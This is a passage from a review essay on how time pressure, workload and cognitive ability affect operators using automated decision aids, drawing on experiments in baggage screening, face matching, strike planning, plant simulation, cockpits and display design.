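A high workload rating also does not identify the people who will cope badly. In *Using Situation Awareness and Workload to Predict Performance in Submarine Track Management*, Loft, Jooste and colleagues (2018) distinguished between comparing different people and comparing the same person at different times. The link that Griffiths and colleagues found between workload and missed conflicts held only when each student was compared with themselves. Students were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict for each point their workload rating rose above their own average, but those who reported more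 workload than other students were no worse at resolving conflicts.

If that figure is a ratio of odds, as is usual in this kind of analysis, a student with a 60% chance of resolving a conflict would have about a 46% chance after a one-point rise. For a control-room supervisor, a rating of 7 is therefore more worrying from someone who normally gives 4 than from someone who always gives 7. Students were also 1.13 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point by which they were more tired than others, and 1.40 times less likely for each point by which they were more tired than usual.

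When students trusted the automation more than they usually did, they were 1.36 times more likely to resolve the conflicts it had missed, which is the opposite of what a simple account of overreliance predicts. They may have trusted the automation more when they felt in control of the traffic, which is also when they would have been most likely to notice that it had missed something. Persuading operators to trust a machine therefore wouldn't necessarily make them better at catching its mistakes.

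## Baggage screening and strike planning: how deadlines change the use of automated advice

The experiments so far mostly varied how much operators had to do or how much help they got, and few gave people less time for the same task. It helps to know how a deadline affects operators on average before asking whether it hurts some more than others. Airport baggage screening is well suited to measuring this average effect because each X-ray image requires a separate decision and the experimenter knows the right answer.

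### Advice before or after the person's own look

*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports two laboratory experiments in which every participant inspected X-rays under two time limits, 4.5 and 9 seconds per image. Some participants worked without an aid, some had a highly reliable aid and some had one of low reliability. The aid gave its advice before the inspection in Experiment 1 and after it in Experiment 2, where the participant then made a final decision.

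The shorter time limit harmed performance with or without an aid when the advice came first, but harmed only the people working manually when the advice came afterwards. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

The order may matter because advice given first changes how the screener inspects the bag. A screener who has just seen "no threat" may stop looking sooner, so the inspection adds little to the advice. If screeners look first, they form a separate judgement and can then use the advice to catch mistakes made in a hurry. However, the comparison is between two experiments, and the difference in results may be due to chance. A single experiment that randomly assigned people to one order or the other would be more convincing.

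In a related experiment, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices 5 or 10 seconds to search each bag for a gun or knife. After a brief glimpse of the whole image, participants uncovered it piece by piece with the mouse, which let the researchers record how much each person searched. For half of the 240 bags, a green or red signal first gave the aid's verdict, which was correct 85% of the time.

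Participants with 10 seconds judged 90.4% of the bags correctly, and those with 5 seconds judged 83.7% correctly. The difference was larger for bags that contained a weapon (9.4 percentage points) than for harmless ones (4.0), so hurrying mainly led people to miss weapons. As in Experiment 1, the aid did not reduce this effect. It slightly lowered average accuracy, from 88.3% to 86.3%. People using the aid did slightly better than the aid alone, but worse than people working without it. The aid wrongly flagged 8 of the 30 harmless bags in each block, and people who could already do the task well had little to gain from it.

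With the aid, people also uncovered less of the harmless bags before deciding. Rieger and Manzey found something similar in a later study, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, in which participants looked for target letters in a simulated medical image. They measured sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell images with a target from images without one, regardless of how readily they answer "yes". Time pressure reduced sensitivity when people worked manually but not when they had a highly reliable aid. The result was the same whether the time limit changed between trials or between blocks of trials. But people with the aid were less sensitive than the aid alone, with or without time pressure.

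Participants in that study searched less when they were rushed and when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey take this as a sign that people followed the advice without checking it thoroughly. That is a reasonable explanation for the effect of the aid, but a shorter deadline leaves less time to search even for people who distrust the aid.

### How overruling a good aid lowers accuracy

When a question has only two possible answers, the final answer is right if the operator accepts correct advice or rejects wrong advice. Therefore

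joint accuracy = reliability × share of correct advice accepted + (1 − reliability) × share of wrong advice rejected

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports an experiment in which 129 US residents recruited online saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and decided whether both photographs showed the same person. A simulated face recognition system then gave its answer, and the participants made a final decision. They knew from their instructions that the system was right 92.3% of the time, but their final answers were right only 78.9% of the time.

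In 1,000 such pairs, the system would be right about 923 and wrong about 77. If people accepted 83% of its correct answers and rejected 27% of its wrong ones, they would get 766 right answers from the first group and 21 from the second. The total of 787, or 78.7%, is almost the same as in the experiment. By overruling the system, people would correct 21 of its mistakes but make 157 new ones.

Catching more of the system's mistakes would not fix this. Someone who caught all 77 but still rejected 17% of the correct answers would get 843 pairs right, 80 fewer than the system alone. To improve on this system, a person has to be more than 12 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one, because the system gives 12 times as many correct answers as wrong ones. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, four times would be enough.

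In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people often overrule good advice because they want to contribute something, underestimate the machine and trust human judgement more. Ignorance of the system's record can't fully explain the face matching result, since participants had been told its accuracy. They also couldn't look at the faces again once the advice appeared, so they had to weigh it against their memory of the faces and how confident they felt. When they had called their first answer a guess, they switched to match correct advice in 30% of trials and wrong advice in 33%. When they had been "definitely" sure, both figures were 6.7%.

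Accuracy isn't always the right standard, because it counts every error equally. A screener who opens a bag that the aid has cleared usually wastes a minute, but may occasionally find a gun. A screener and aid together could therefore make more errors than the aid alone and still be safer, if they miss fewer weapons. But most of the extra errors made by the hurried novices in the 2021 experiment were misses.

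In theory, person and aid should be able to do better than either alone. If they make their errors independently, the best way of combining their evidence gives

joint sensitivity = √(person's sensitivity² + aid's sensitivity²)

A hurried screener with a sensitivity of 2.0 and an aid with a sensitivity of 2.6, values close to those in the 2021 experiment, could together reach about 3.3. That would require a confidence level from each, which a red or green signal doesn't provide. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* compared aided screeners with several statistical models of joint decision-making and again found that people benefited less from the aid than they could have.

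### Replanning a missile strike

Screeners receive advice whether they want it or not. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) describes a strike-planning experiment in which people chose when to ask for it. Participants matched missiles on several ships to missions. Each missile needed the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission, and a good plan also favoured important missions, missiles that were likely to hit and ships due back in port soon. The software could produce a plan at the press of a button. Participants knew that its plans always met the strict requirements but were usually not the best available.

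The analysis covers 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each completed two five-minute scenarios: a calm one in which nothing changed, and a rushed one in which new orders reversed the priorities of the missions after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to revise the plan.

The odds of calling the automation more often were twice as high in the rushed scenario, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.16 to 3.42 times. If a planner had a 40% chance of using it at least once in the calm scenario, doubling the odds would raise the chance to 57%, and the confidence interval corresponds to a range from 44% to 70%. Overall performance did not differ significantly between the scenarios. The researchers also counted three common sequences of mouse actions, such as browsing, evaluating and selecting, which together made up about 85% of planners' actions.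 These did not change significantly either, so planners called the automation more often without clearly changing their strategy. With 16 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change.

Time pressure alone probably doesn't explain the extra calls. The new orders made the old plan obsolete, so participants in the rushed scenario had to make two plans instead of one. A planner who pressed the button once per plan would have used it once in the calm scenario and twice in the rushed one, without relying on it any more. Boussemart and colleagues checked that calls did not differ in the first three and a half minutes, which rules out a difference between the scenarios at the start but doesn't separate the effect of the shorter deadline from that of having to plan again. A cleaner experiment would reverse the priorities in both scenarios and leave 90 seconds in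 one and five minutes in the other.

Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the automation when the orders changed but had been under too much pressure to think of it. The extra workload clearly overwhelmed some participants. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, also name higher perceived workload as a possible effect of time pressure. A deadline can thus make help more useful but people less likely to think of asking for it, at least when they have had little practice. Participants did better in their second scenario than in their first, which suggests they were still learning the task.

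### Do people simply rely more on automation when rushed?

The claim has some direct support. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) gave people a simulated drone task with an aid that helped them detect targets. People under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was not. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) summarises another experiment by Rice and Keller. People with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while people in a hurry tended to comply and did at least as well as the aid. The 2013 follow-up found that rushing people brought less benefit when the targets were easy to find.

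The face matching experiment shows why a rise in reliance can be hard to interpret. The accuracy of the first answers in the table was calculated from the published averages.

| Viewing time | First answers right | Final answers right | Answers changed |
|--|--|--|--|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

People changed their answers more often when they had seen the faces for only 2 seconds. But their first answers were also worse, so they disagreed with an accurate system more often and had more chances to change. If we assume, as a rough approximation, that they disagreed with it as often as they were wrong, they changed their answers in about 48% of disagreements after 2 seconds, 49% after 5 and 46% after 10. On this estimate, they were hardly more deferential when rushed. The advice narrowed the accuracy gap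 between the 2-second and 10-second conditions from 4.8 points to 2.2, mainly because people made more mistakes for it to correct after 2 seconds.

Rushed participants were not significantly more likely to adopt the system's errors, but this is weak reassurance because the system made only two errors in each condition. Its wrong advice reduced the number of right answers by 44% after 2 seconds and by 31% after 10 seconds. A larger experiment might confirm this difference.

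Experts seem to respond in a similar way. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate in view. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The researchers measured reliance by how far the second estimate moved from the first towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption). Reliance averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

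For an expert who first said 40% when the AI said 60%, this is the difference between final estimates of 49.6% and 50.8%. Part of this small shift may be an artefact. Hurried first estimates are probably less consistent, so a second estimate would tend to lie further from the first even if the expert gave the AI no extra weight. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of cases with or without the countdown, but the resulting errors were larger with it.

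Other results go against the claim that time pressure makes people depend more on automated advice. In 2021, Rieger and colleagues found no sign that people depended more on the aid with 5 seconds than with 10. They point out that earlier experiments used much stronger time pressure, which may have left people little choice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a study in which people accepted AI recommendations more often when they had more time to decide. This could happen if people need time to understand a recommendation before giving up their own answer.

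Researchers disagree about what the 2020 baggage experiments showed about reliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite them as an example of reduced reliance under time pressure. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, stress that participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations. Both could be true, since people can accept a lot of bad advice and still accept less of it when they hurry. In Salatino and colleagues' own experiment, 36 Belgian military cadets and officers had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch a drone attack. Neither the deadline nor AI advice significantly changed how often they attacked, but both made them feel less responsible. The share of attacks doesn't measure how often people followed the advice, so this is only indirect evidence about reliance.

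The claim is therefore too simple as a general rule. Deadlines fairly consistently weaken people's own judgements, so good advice can correct more errors. Whether people also become more willing to defer to the aid seems to depend on how tight the deadline is, how good the aid is and whether they have time to make sense of its advice.

### Averages and individuals

None of these experiments examined whether the deadline's effect varied with scores on an ability test, so they can't show whose performance suffers most. An average rise in reliance of 0.06 could mean that everyone's reliance rose by 0.06, or that it rose by 0.18 for a third of the participants and didn't change for the rest. The 2021 baggage experiment can't distinguish these cases, because each participant worked under only one time limit.

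Testing everyone under both time limits helps, but one person's change is still hard to measure. In the face matching experiment, each person judged 26 pairs per time limit. Chance alone would make the difference between a person's two scores vary by about 11 percentage points, while the deadline changed the accuracy of final answers by only about 2 percentage points on average. If a researcher correlated these individual changes with working memory, the differences between people's changes would mostly be due to chance.

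People may differ in how they use automated advice. Among the pathologists, each step up in experience, for example from 5–10 years to 10–15, was associated with 0.06 less reliance on the AI, as large as the average effect of the countdown. But Rosbach and colleagues analysed experience and time pressure separately, so it is unknown whether the countdown also changed experienced pathologists' reliance less. In the strike-planning experiment, some participants refused to use an algorithm that they knew to be imperfect, and they seemed to struggle most when the orders changed. The man with the best score in the rushed scenario considered the algorithm good enough, used it after the new orders arrived and then improved its plan by changing a pair of missiles. His success may have had more to do with his attitude to an imperfect plan than with his memory or attention, so an experiment on ability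 and deadlines would need to measure attitude as well as ability.

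## A plant simulation and a cockpit: ability when events come fast

Deadlines worsen people's judgement on average, but that average doesn't show whether a faster pace widens the gap between more and less able operators. Two sets of experiments come closest to answering this. In one, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had students run a simulated water plant at two speeds, with almost no automation. In the other, students monitored an automated cockpit in which one failure sometimes followed another, but the experimenters did not vary the pace. The plant results suggest that a fast pace holds less able operators back mainly while they are learning. There is much less evidence that it widens the gap among people who already know the job.

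### Two predictions about pressure

Pressure might magnify differences in ability because weaker operators run out of capacity first. Suppose a stronger operator needs 8 seconds to deal with an event, a weaker one needs 12, and any event that an operator can't get to is lost. Then

share of events handled = time between events ÷ time needed per event

up to a maximum of 100%.

| Time between events | Stronger operator | Weaker operator | Ability gap |
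|--|--|--|--|
| 15 seconds | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 10 seconds | 100% | 83% | 17 |
| 8 seconds | 100% | 67% | 33 |
| 6 seconds | 75% | 50% | 25 |
| 4 seconds | 50% | 33% | 17 |

The gap between stronger and weaker operators is widest at the pace where the stronger operator can only just keep up. At faster paces, both fall behind and the gap narrows. An experiment that compared 15 seconds with 8 would find that time pressure widens the gap, one that compared 8 with 4 would find that it narrows the gap, and one that compared 10 with 4 would find no change. Testing the prediction properly therefore requires more than two speeds.

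Research on mental arithmetic offers the opposite prediction, that pressure shrinks the gap by pushing everyone to the same shortcut. Beilock and DeCaro (2007), in *From Poor Performance to Success Under Stress*, had 92 undergraduates judge statements such as "34 ≡ 18 (mod 4)". The full method is to subtract the second number from the first and divide the result by the third. The statement is true if there is no remainder, as in this example (16 ÷ 4 = 4). A shortcut is to answer "true" whenever all the numbers are even. That works here but fails for 52 ≡ 16 (mod 8), because 36 ÷ 8 leaves a remainder.

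Without pressure, students with larger working memories used the full method more often and were more accurate. Under pressure, they turned to shortcuts and their accuracy fell. In a second experiment, where a simple strategy worked best, students with smaller working memories had the advantage without pressure. Those with larger working memories did best under pressure, when they switched to the simple strategy. When both groups use the same shortcut, the gap between them can close because students with larger working memories get worse or better, depending on how good the shortcut is.

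The pressure in these experiments came from high stakes, which may fill working memory with worry. A faster pace instead leaves less time, so the prediction applies to operators only by analogy. The obvious shortcut for operators would be to accept every recommendation unchecked. If they all did that, their accuracy would equal the automation's reliability, and ability would make no difference.

### A water plant at two speeds

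Gonzalez (2005), in *Task Workload and Cognitive Abilities in Dynamic Decision Making*, tested 51 students on a simulated water purification plant. Water arrives at unpredictable times in a network of tanks, and the operator has to pump it through before a series of deadlines. At most five pumps can run at once, and each needs a clean-up period after the operator switches it on or off. A pump in use on one tank is unavailable for another, so a poor decision can cause trouble several minutes later. The score is the percentage of 1,080 gallons pumped through on time. Lerch, Gonzalez and Lebiere (1999) explain in *Learning Under High Cognitive Workload* that the task is a simplified version of mail sorting at the US Postal Service, with water in place of mail and pumps in place of sorting machines.

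The plant has hardly any automation. The software turns off a pump when its tank is empty and starts pumps that the operator has queued, but it doesn't recommend actions or choose between tanks. The experiment therefore can't show how ability affects the use of automated advice. It is still relevant because operators have to do this kind of work when automation fails and they take over a process that keeps running. It also varied pace more cleanly than the drone experiments did, by running the same events at different speeds.

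Gonzalez assigned each student to one of three groups for two days of practice:

- The slow group (19 students) had 24 minutes for each trial.
- The fast group (14 students) had 8 minutes for the same events.
- The load group (18 students) had 24 minutes but also had to watch warning lights and gauges and respond to radio messages.

Students made about 44 decisions per trial, or one every 33 seconds in a 24-minute trial and one every 11 seconds in an 8-minute trial. Everyone practised for 48 minutes a day, so over two days the fast group completed twelve practice trials and the others four. On the third day, all three groups did six fast trials without the extra tasks.

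Before practising, the students took Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, a 60-item test of general intellectual ability. Each item shows a pattern with a piece missing, and the test-taker picks the piece that completes it. The test mainly measures fluid intelligence, which was missing from the Air Force review's results on performance with automation.

Students with higher Raven scores performed better overall. This advantage, averaged over practice and test, did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.86, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no true difference). The relation between ability and improvement from practice to the final day did differ between the groups (p = 0.03). The slow group improved significantly, even though its final trials ran three times as fast as its practice trials, and its students with low Raven scores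 gained the most. The fast and load groups did not improve significantly.

Gonzalez concludes that high workload does more harm to people with low cognitive ability. That is a fair description of how they learned, but it doesn't mean that the gap between low and high scorers widens as soon as the pace rises. In the slow group, the gap narrowed when the pace tripled, because the low scorers were still catching up. Raven scores accounted for about 44% of the variance in performance in the slow group, compared with 8% in the other two groups combined. These figures don't show that ability matters more under pressure, though the groups are too small to show that it matters less.

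Even the result for learning is fragile. Gonzalez reports that the larger gains of low scorers within the slow group were statistically significant, but the published test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison across all three groups is significant, but it included only 51 people.

Two features of the scores may also have hidden part of the gap. All the students did well on the Raven test, scoring 45 to 60 with an average of 53.6, so the "low scorers" were low only compared with other students. On the plant task, the students averaged 84% during practice and 88% on the final day, while a program that chose pumps at random, but never left one idle, averaged 83%. When many people do little better than chance, their scores depend little on how well they reason, so a reasoning test can't predict those scores well.

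The practical lesson is to let weaker trainees start slowly. The fast group gained less than the slow group, even though it practised at exactly the pace of the final test and completed three times as many trials. The load group's results suggest that a fast pace isn't the only problem. Extra tasks seem to have interfered with learning in much the same way, although a comparison of 14 people with 18 could miss a moderate difference.

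### Who falls back on a simple rule

A student who isn't improving may be relying on a rule that works only moderately well. Lerch and colleagues looked for this in an earlier analysis of 33 people who ran the plant at the slow or fast pace. The slow and fast groups in the 2005 article also total 33, and the procedures match, so they are probably the same students, and the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence.

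The researchers compared each decision with several standard rules. One was to pump the tank with the least slack, meaning the least time to spare given its deadline and the amount of water in it. They scored each decision as

fit = 1 − (slack of chosen tank − lowest slack) ÷ (highest slack − lowest slack)

If three tanks have 2, 5 and 10 minutes to spare, choosing the first gives a fit of 1, the second about 0.63 and the third 0. Trials with a closer fit to the rule had worse results, after allowing for Raven scores and for how well students used the available pump time. The rule ignores how a choice affects the rest of the network. The students who learned most followed it less as time went on. Lerch and colleagues suggest that these students were building up a store of particular situations and what had worked in them, which takes spare mental capacity while the plant is running.

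Low scorers who trained at the fast pace followed the rule increasingly closely from the first day to the third. Low scorers who trained at the slow pace followed it closely at first and then less closely. High scorers relied on it less from the start, and their use of it declined at either pace.

These results count against the prediction that pressure pushes everyone to the same shortcut. The fast pace seems to have kept the weaker students on a simple rule while the stronger ones moved beyond it, which would widen the gap between them over time. This may not conflict with the arithmetic experiments, where students with larger working memories gave up a demanding method because pressure had used up the capacity it needed. Eight minutes per trial may have left the strongest plant operators enough capacity to keep learning, and a four-minute trial might have made them return to the rule as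 well.

It is less clear that poor working memory held the weaker students back. Spatial working memory predicted performance on its own, but not once the researchers included Raven scores, and verbal working memory did not predict it at all. *Learning and Cognitive Modeling in Real-Time Dynamic Decision Making* (Lerch, 2002) likewise reports that time pressure and high workload mainly harmed people with low fluid intelligence. A designer who only displayed more information, to spare operators' memories, might therefore miss the main difficulty.

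Work with automated advice provides a little evidence on shortcuts. The pathologists whom Rosbach and colleagues tested differed as much in their reliance on the AI with a countdown as without one, with a standard deviation of 0.13 in both cases. If the deadline had pushed them all towards accepting the advice, their reliance should have become more similar. There is no sign that it did, although noisier estimates under the countdown could have hidden some convergence.

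### Cognitive lock-up in the cockpit

On 29 December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines flight broke off their landing near Miami because they suspected a fault in the nose gear. They climbed to 2,000 feet and set the autopilot. According to *Cognitive Lockup*, the three crew members and a fourth person in the cockpit became engrossed in the fault. Despite an altitude alarm, they did not notice the aircraft losing height, and it crashed, killing most of the people on board.

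Cognitive lock-up is the tendency to deal with problems one at a time and to stay with the current one even when another is more urgent. In *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures* (2016), Meike Jipp of the German Aerospace Center studied whether some people are more prone to it. The 85 participants were students aged 18 to 39. According to EHS Today's *Multi-Tasking and Working Memory*, they monitored a flight display and an engine warning display similar to those in an Airbus A320. The autopilot failed first, and in some cases an engine failure followed. Jipp recorded how long participants took to react to each failure.

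Jipp also gave them standard tests of working memory, including the flexibility to switch between tasks, and of sustained attention, the ability to stay alert to a task over a long period. As Jipp had expected, people reacted more slowly to the second failure than to the first. Those who scored higher on either ability reacted faster to both failures, with a small advantage at the first and a larger one at the second.

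The cockpit experiment is the best support for the prediction that time pressure magnifies differences in ability, and unlike the plant experiment it involves automation. But the second failure gave the operator more work as well as less time to do it, so the experiment varied task load at least as much as time pressure. The type of failure may matter too. If the engine display is harder to read than the autopilot's, the display could account for some of the extra delay and some of the high scorers' extra advantage.

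The gap can also grow when people switch equally readily. For example, a second failure might occur 6 seconds after the first, and everyone might deal with the first before looking at the second.

| | High scorer | Low scorer | Ability gap |
|--|--|--|--|
| Time to notice a failure | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 1 second |
| Time until the first failure is fixed | 10 seconds | 14 seconds | 4 seconds |
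| Reaction time to the second failure | 10 − 6 + 2 = 6 seconds | 14 − 6 + 3 = 11 seconds | 5 seconds |

Both operators are equally locked up, in that both finish the first job before starting the second. The low scorer reacts 5 seconds later mainly because the first job took longer. In a cockpit the delay is equally dangerous whether it comes from lock-up or from a slow first job. But training people to switch tasks would address lock-up, while practice at fixing common faults would shorten the wait before the second job.

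In *The effect of time pressure and task completion on the occurrence of cognitive lockup*, Schreuder and Mioch (2011) tested whether a tight deadline makes lock-up worse. The 46 participants were mostly students and staff or trainees of a Dutch research institute. They fought simulated fires on a ship by asking yes-or-no questions about each fire and then choosing the right action. While they worked on an ordinary fire, an urgent one broke out that was worth three times as many points. They had either 20 to 25 seconds to deal with the ordinary fire, which was barely enough, or a comfortable 55 seconds.

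The deadline made no significant difference to how often people finished the ordinary fire first. They were much more likely to stay with it when they were close to finishing, doing so in 43% of cases when they had already asked three questions about it and 11% when they had asked only one. With practice, the overall rate fell from 34% on people's first attempt at each scenario to 21% on their second. Lock-up thus seems to come partly from a wish to complete what is nearly done, which isn't obviously a matter of memory or attention.

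Schreuder and Mioch caution that their result applies to fixed deadlines, and that a situation that worsens at varying speeds might affect people differently. They also did not test abilities, so a deadline could have made some people more prone to lock-up and others less without changing the average. Still, the finding weakens the case that time pressure caused the larger gap at the second failure in Jipp's study.

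Jipp suggests choosing operators partly for working memory and sustained attention, training them, and having the automation rank failures by priority. Another option is to test people directly on fast, interrupted work. A University of Washington news release describes such a test by the psychologists Susan Joslyn and Earl Hunt. Test-takers sort hidden objects into bins by asking about their colour, size and shape, while new objects interrupt them. In five experiments with nearly 400 people, those who did well on this test also tended to do well in simulations of emergency dispatching and air traffic control. In one experiment, high scorers also learned the dispatcher's job faster.

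That makes the test promising for selection, but it doesn't show that ability matters more when events come fast. To show that, researchers would also need to know how well the same scores predict performance in a slow version of each job. Joslyn and Hunt had only preliminary evidence that the test measures something other than general intelligence, so it might be a quicker way to find the people the Raven test would pick.

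### Which ability matters changes with practice

Jipp's second study, *Expertise Development With Different Types of Automation*, suggests that which operators are stronger depends on the automation and on how far training has progressed, whereas both predictions treat some operators as stronger in general. Sixty-one beginners controlled simulated air traffic over 16 trials with information automation or decision automation. Jipp tested their working memory capacity and their information-processing ability, roughly how well they take in and reason about new material.

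Performance improved with practice and was better with decision automation. Of the two kinds of automation, decision automation required more information processing at the start. Jipp argues that its proposals about what to do prompt people to reason about the task, which takes effort at first but speeds up learning later.

Information automation increased the load on working memory late in learning. This is surprising because practice usually makes a task less demanding. Jipp's explanation is that operators have to process the additional information along with everything else, which interferes with reasoning about the task and slows learning.

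Load here is inferred from how the learners' abilities related to their progress, not from their own reports of how hard they were working. Sixty-one people is also a small sample for separating the effects of two abilities, two kinds of automation and several stages of practice. The pattern would need to be replicated before anyone used it to select operators.

If it does, a single ability test at the start of training could mislead an employer. Someone who reasons quickly but has a small working memory might lead the class in the first few trials with decision automation, but fall behind in the later trials of a course that uses information automation. A faster pace could then widen the gap between two trainees in one week and narrow it in another, depending on which ability the work strained. The plant experiment can't rule this out, because its students practised for less than two and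 a half hours in total.

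## Redesigned displays and the gap between operators

Employers can respond to differences in ability by choosing operators carefully or training them for longer. Designers can also change the display so that operators see something they previously had to picture, remember or work out. Experiments with redesigned displays have produced very different results. One new display helped people of high and low ability but left the gap between them unchanged. In another experiment, two new displays seemed to remove the gap. In a third, the new display worked best for people with a particular way of thinking.

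Few experiments have compared displays in this way. Szalma traces the neglect of individual differences partly to the origins of human factors in experimental psychology, which looks for mechanisms that everyone shares. In two of these few experiments, people searched for files and menu items without automation. The results are only indirect evidence about operators, but they show which mental step required the ability.

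### Getting lost among files

*Accommodating individual differences in searching a hierarchical file system* (Vicente, 1987), a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, investigated why some people search a system of nested directories much faster than others. In the first experiment, tests of vocabulary and spatial ability were the best predictors of performance, together accounting for 45% of the variance. The spatial test was the stronger predictor, and people with low spatial ability took twice as long on average as people with high spatial ability. Experience alone did not predict performance.

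Vicente then compared the commands the two groups used and found that people with low spatial ability were getting lost. Someone three levels down the wrong branch has to know where they are, how far back to go and which branch to try next. If the screen shows only the current directory, they have to picture the rest of the hierarchy.

To help with this, Vicente added a partial map of the hierarchy and a graphic indicator of the current file position. Both changes drew on the idea of visual momentum, which is how easily people can relate one screen to the next. In a second experiment, people with high and low spatial ability used the old verbal interface and the new graphical one. With the graphical interface, performance improved and people's choice of commands changed in the ways Vicente had predicted. But the relative difference between the two groups stayed constant. If this means the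 ratio between their times, low scorers saved more seconds than high scorers but the same proportion of their time.

The map may have failed to narrow the gap because it was partial, so users still had to picture some of the structure. Reading a map also takes spatial ability, so the people who most needed this one may have had the most trouble using it. The experiment can't show which reason is right, because Vicente introduced the map and the indicator together and did not test a complete map.

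The new interface also reduced the variation within each group. This could make a spatial test a better predictor of performance, even though the ratio between the groups hadn't changed. Here is an example with invented times, in seconds:

| | Old interface | New interface |
|--|--|--|
| Low scorers' average | 200 | 160 |
| High scorers' average | 100 | 80 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 50 | 30 |
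| Gap in standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Chance that a high scorer beats a low scorer | 92% | 97% |

Low scorers still take twice as long as high scorers, but the two groups overlap less. The smaller spread also helps employers because the slowest low scorers gain more than the average low scorer does. The slowest 5% took more than 282 seconds with the old interface and take more than 209 with the new one. Some of any fall in variation is automatic, since cutting everyone's time by 20% would also cut the standard deviation by 20%, from 50 seconds to 40. Only a larger fall would show that the slowest people in each group benefited more than the others.

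### Menus with the structure in view

Salvendy and Stanney (1992), in *Diversity in Field-Articulation and Its Implications for Human-Computer Interface Design*, tried to remove the difficulty altogether. They gave 74 people spatial, visual and verbal tests and selected two groups of 12. One group had low spatial ability and tended to think in words, and the other had high spatial ability and tended to think in pictures. Each person completed 50 searches with each of three designs:

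- a conventional hierarchical menu, where users had to work out the structure for themselves
- a graphical layout, which displayed the structure
- an outline, which made it unnecessary to work out a structure

The low spatial group performed 18% worse than the high spatial group with the conventional menu, but Salvendy and Stanney detected no difference between the groups with the graphical layout or the outline. *Information Visualization*, a 1995 journal article, reports the same pattern for what appear to be the same three designs, so the two publications are best counted as one line of evidence. *Information Visualization* attributes the result to users no longer having to visualise the structure.

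The contrast with Vicente's partial map is suggestive, but the two experiments started with gaps of different sizes. Low scorers in Vicente's first experiment took twice as long as high scorers, while those in the menu experiment were 18% worse. If each display removed a fifth of the gap, the first gap would fall to about 80% and the second to about 14%. The change in the smaller gap would be much harder to distinguish from noise, even though both displays had worked equally well.

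An outline can also close a gap by slowing down the strongest users. Imagine 64 items arranged in three levels of menus, with four options at each level. Someone who makes no wrong turns reads about 2.5 options per level, or 7.5 in total. If all 64 items are in one long list, the same person reads about 32.5 before reaching the right one. Suppose each option takes half a second to read and each wrong turn in the menu costs 10 seconds. The times would then be:

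| | Wrong turns per search | Menu | List |
|--|--|--|--|
| High spatial ability | 0.5 | 8.75 seconds | 16.25 seconds |
| Low spatial ability | 2 | 23.75 seconds | 16.25 seconds |

The list removes the gap between the two groups, but the average across both stays at 16.25 seconds. A real outline with headings would be quicker to scan than this list.

### Why finding no difference doesn't prove equality

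With 12 people in each group, an experiment can miss a substantial gap. Suppose people with high spatial ability take 100 seconds with the old menu and people with low spatial ability take 118, and that times within each group have a standard deviation of 18 seconds. The margin of error for the difference between two groups is

margin = 2.07 × standard deviation × √(2 ÷ number of people per group)

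which here is about 15 seconds. (The multiplier 2.07 gives a 95% confidence interval for groups of this size.) The gap of 18 seconds is statistically significant, because its confidence interval runs from about 3 to 33 seconds and excludes zero. If the gap with a new display is 8 seconds, the interval runs from about −7 to 23. That gap is not significant, but the interval also includes 18 seconds, so the data are compatible with a gap as large as before.

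These results also would not show that the gap had narrowed. The estimated reduction is 10 seconds, and if the same people used both displays and their times on the two correlated 0.50, its margin of error would again be about 15 seconds. The reduction would therefore not be significant, even though the gap was significant with the old menu and not with the new display. To show that a display narrows the gap, researchers have to test the change in the gap directly.

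To show that two groups perform equally well, researchers must decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the true difference is probably smaller. If the smallest difference that matters is 5 seconds and the groups are in fact equal, an experiment would need about 220 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the difference is smaller than that. Running 50 searches per display makes each person's average more precise, but it cannot make up for having so few people, because much of the uncertainty comes from differences between people.

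Salvendy and Stanney improved their chances of finding an effect by choosing people from the extremes. If they had selected on a single normally distributed score, the top 12 and bottom 12 of 74 would differ by about three standard deviations, far more than two people picked at random usually do. Even so, if spatial ability correlated about 0.28 with performance on a new display, the comparison would have had only about an even chance of detecting the relationship. A correlation of that size is about half the pooled figure for spatial ability in Brady and colleagues' review, but it could still matter to an employer.

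The selection also makes the result harder to interpret, because the groups differed in preference as well as spatial ability. The low spatial group preferred words to pictures, and the outline may have helped them partly because it is made of words. If so, it would be less helpful to someone with low spatial ability who prefers pictures. A larger experiment could separate the two by including all four combinations of ability and preference.

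### Displays based on how a plant works

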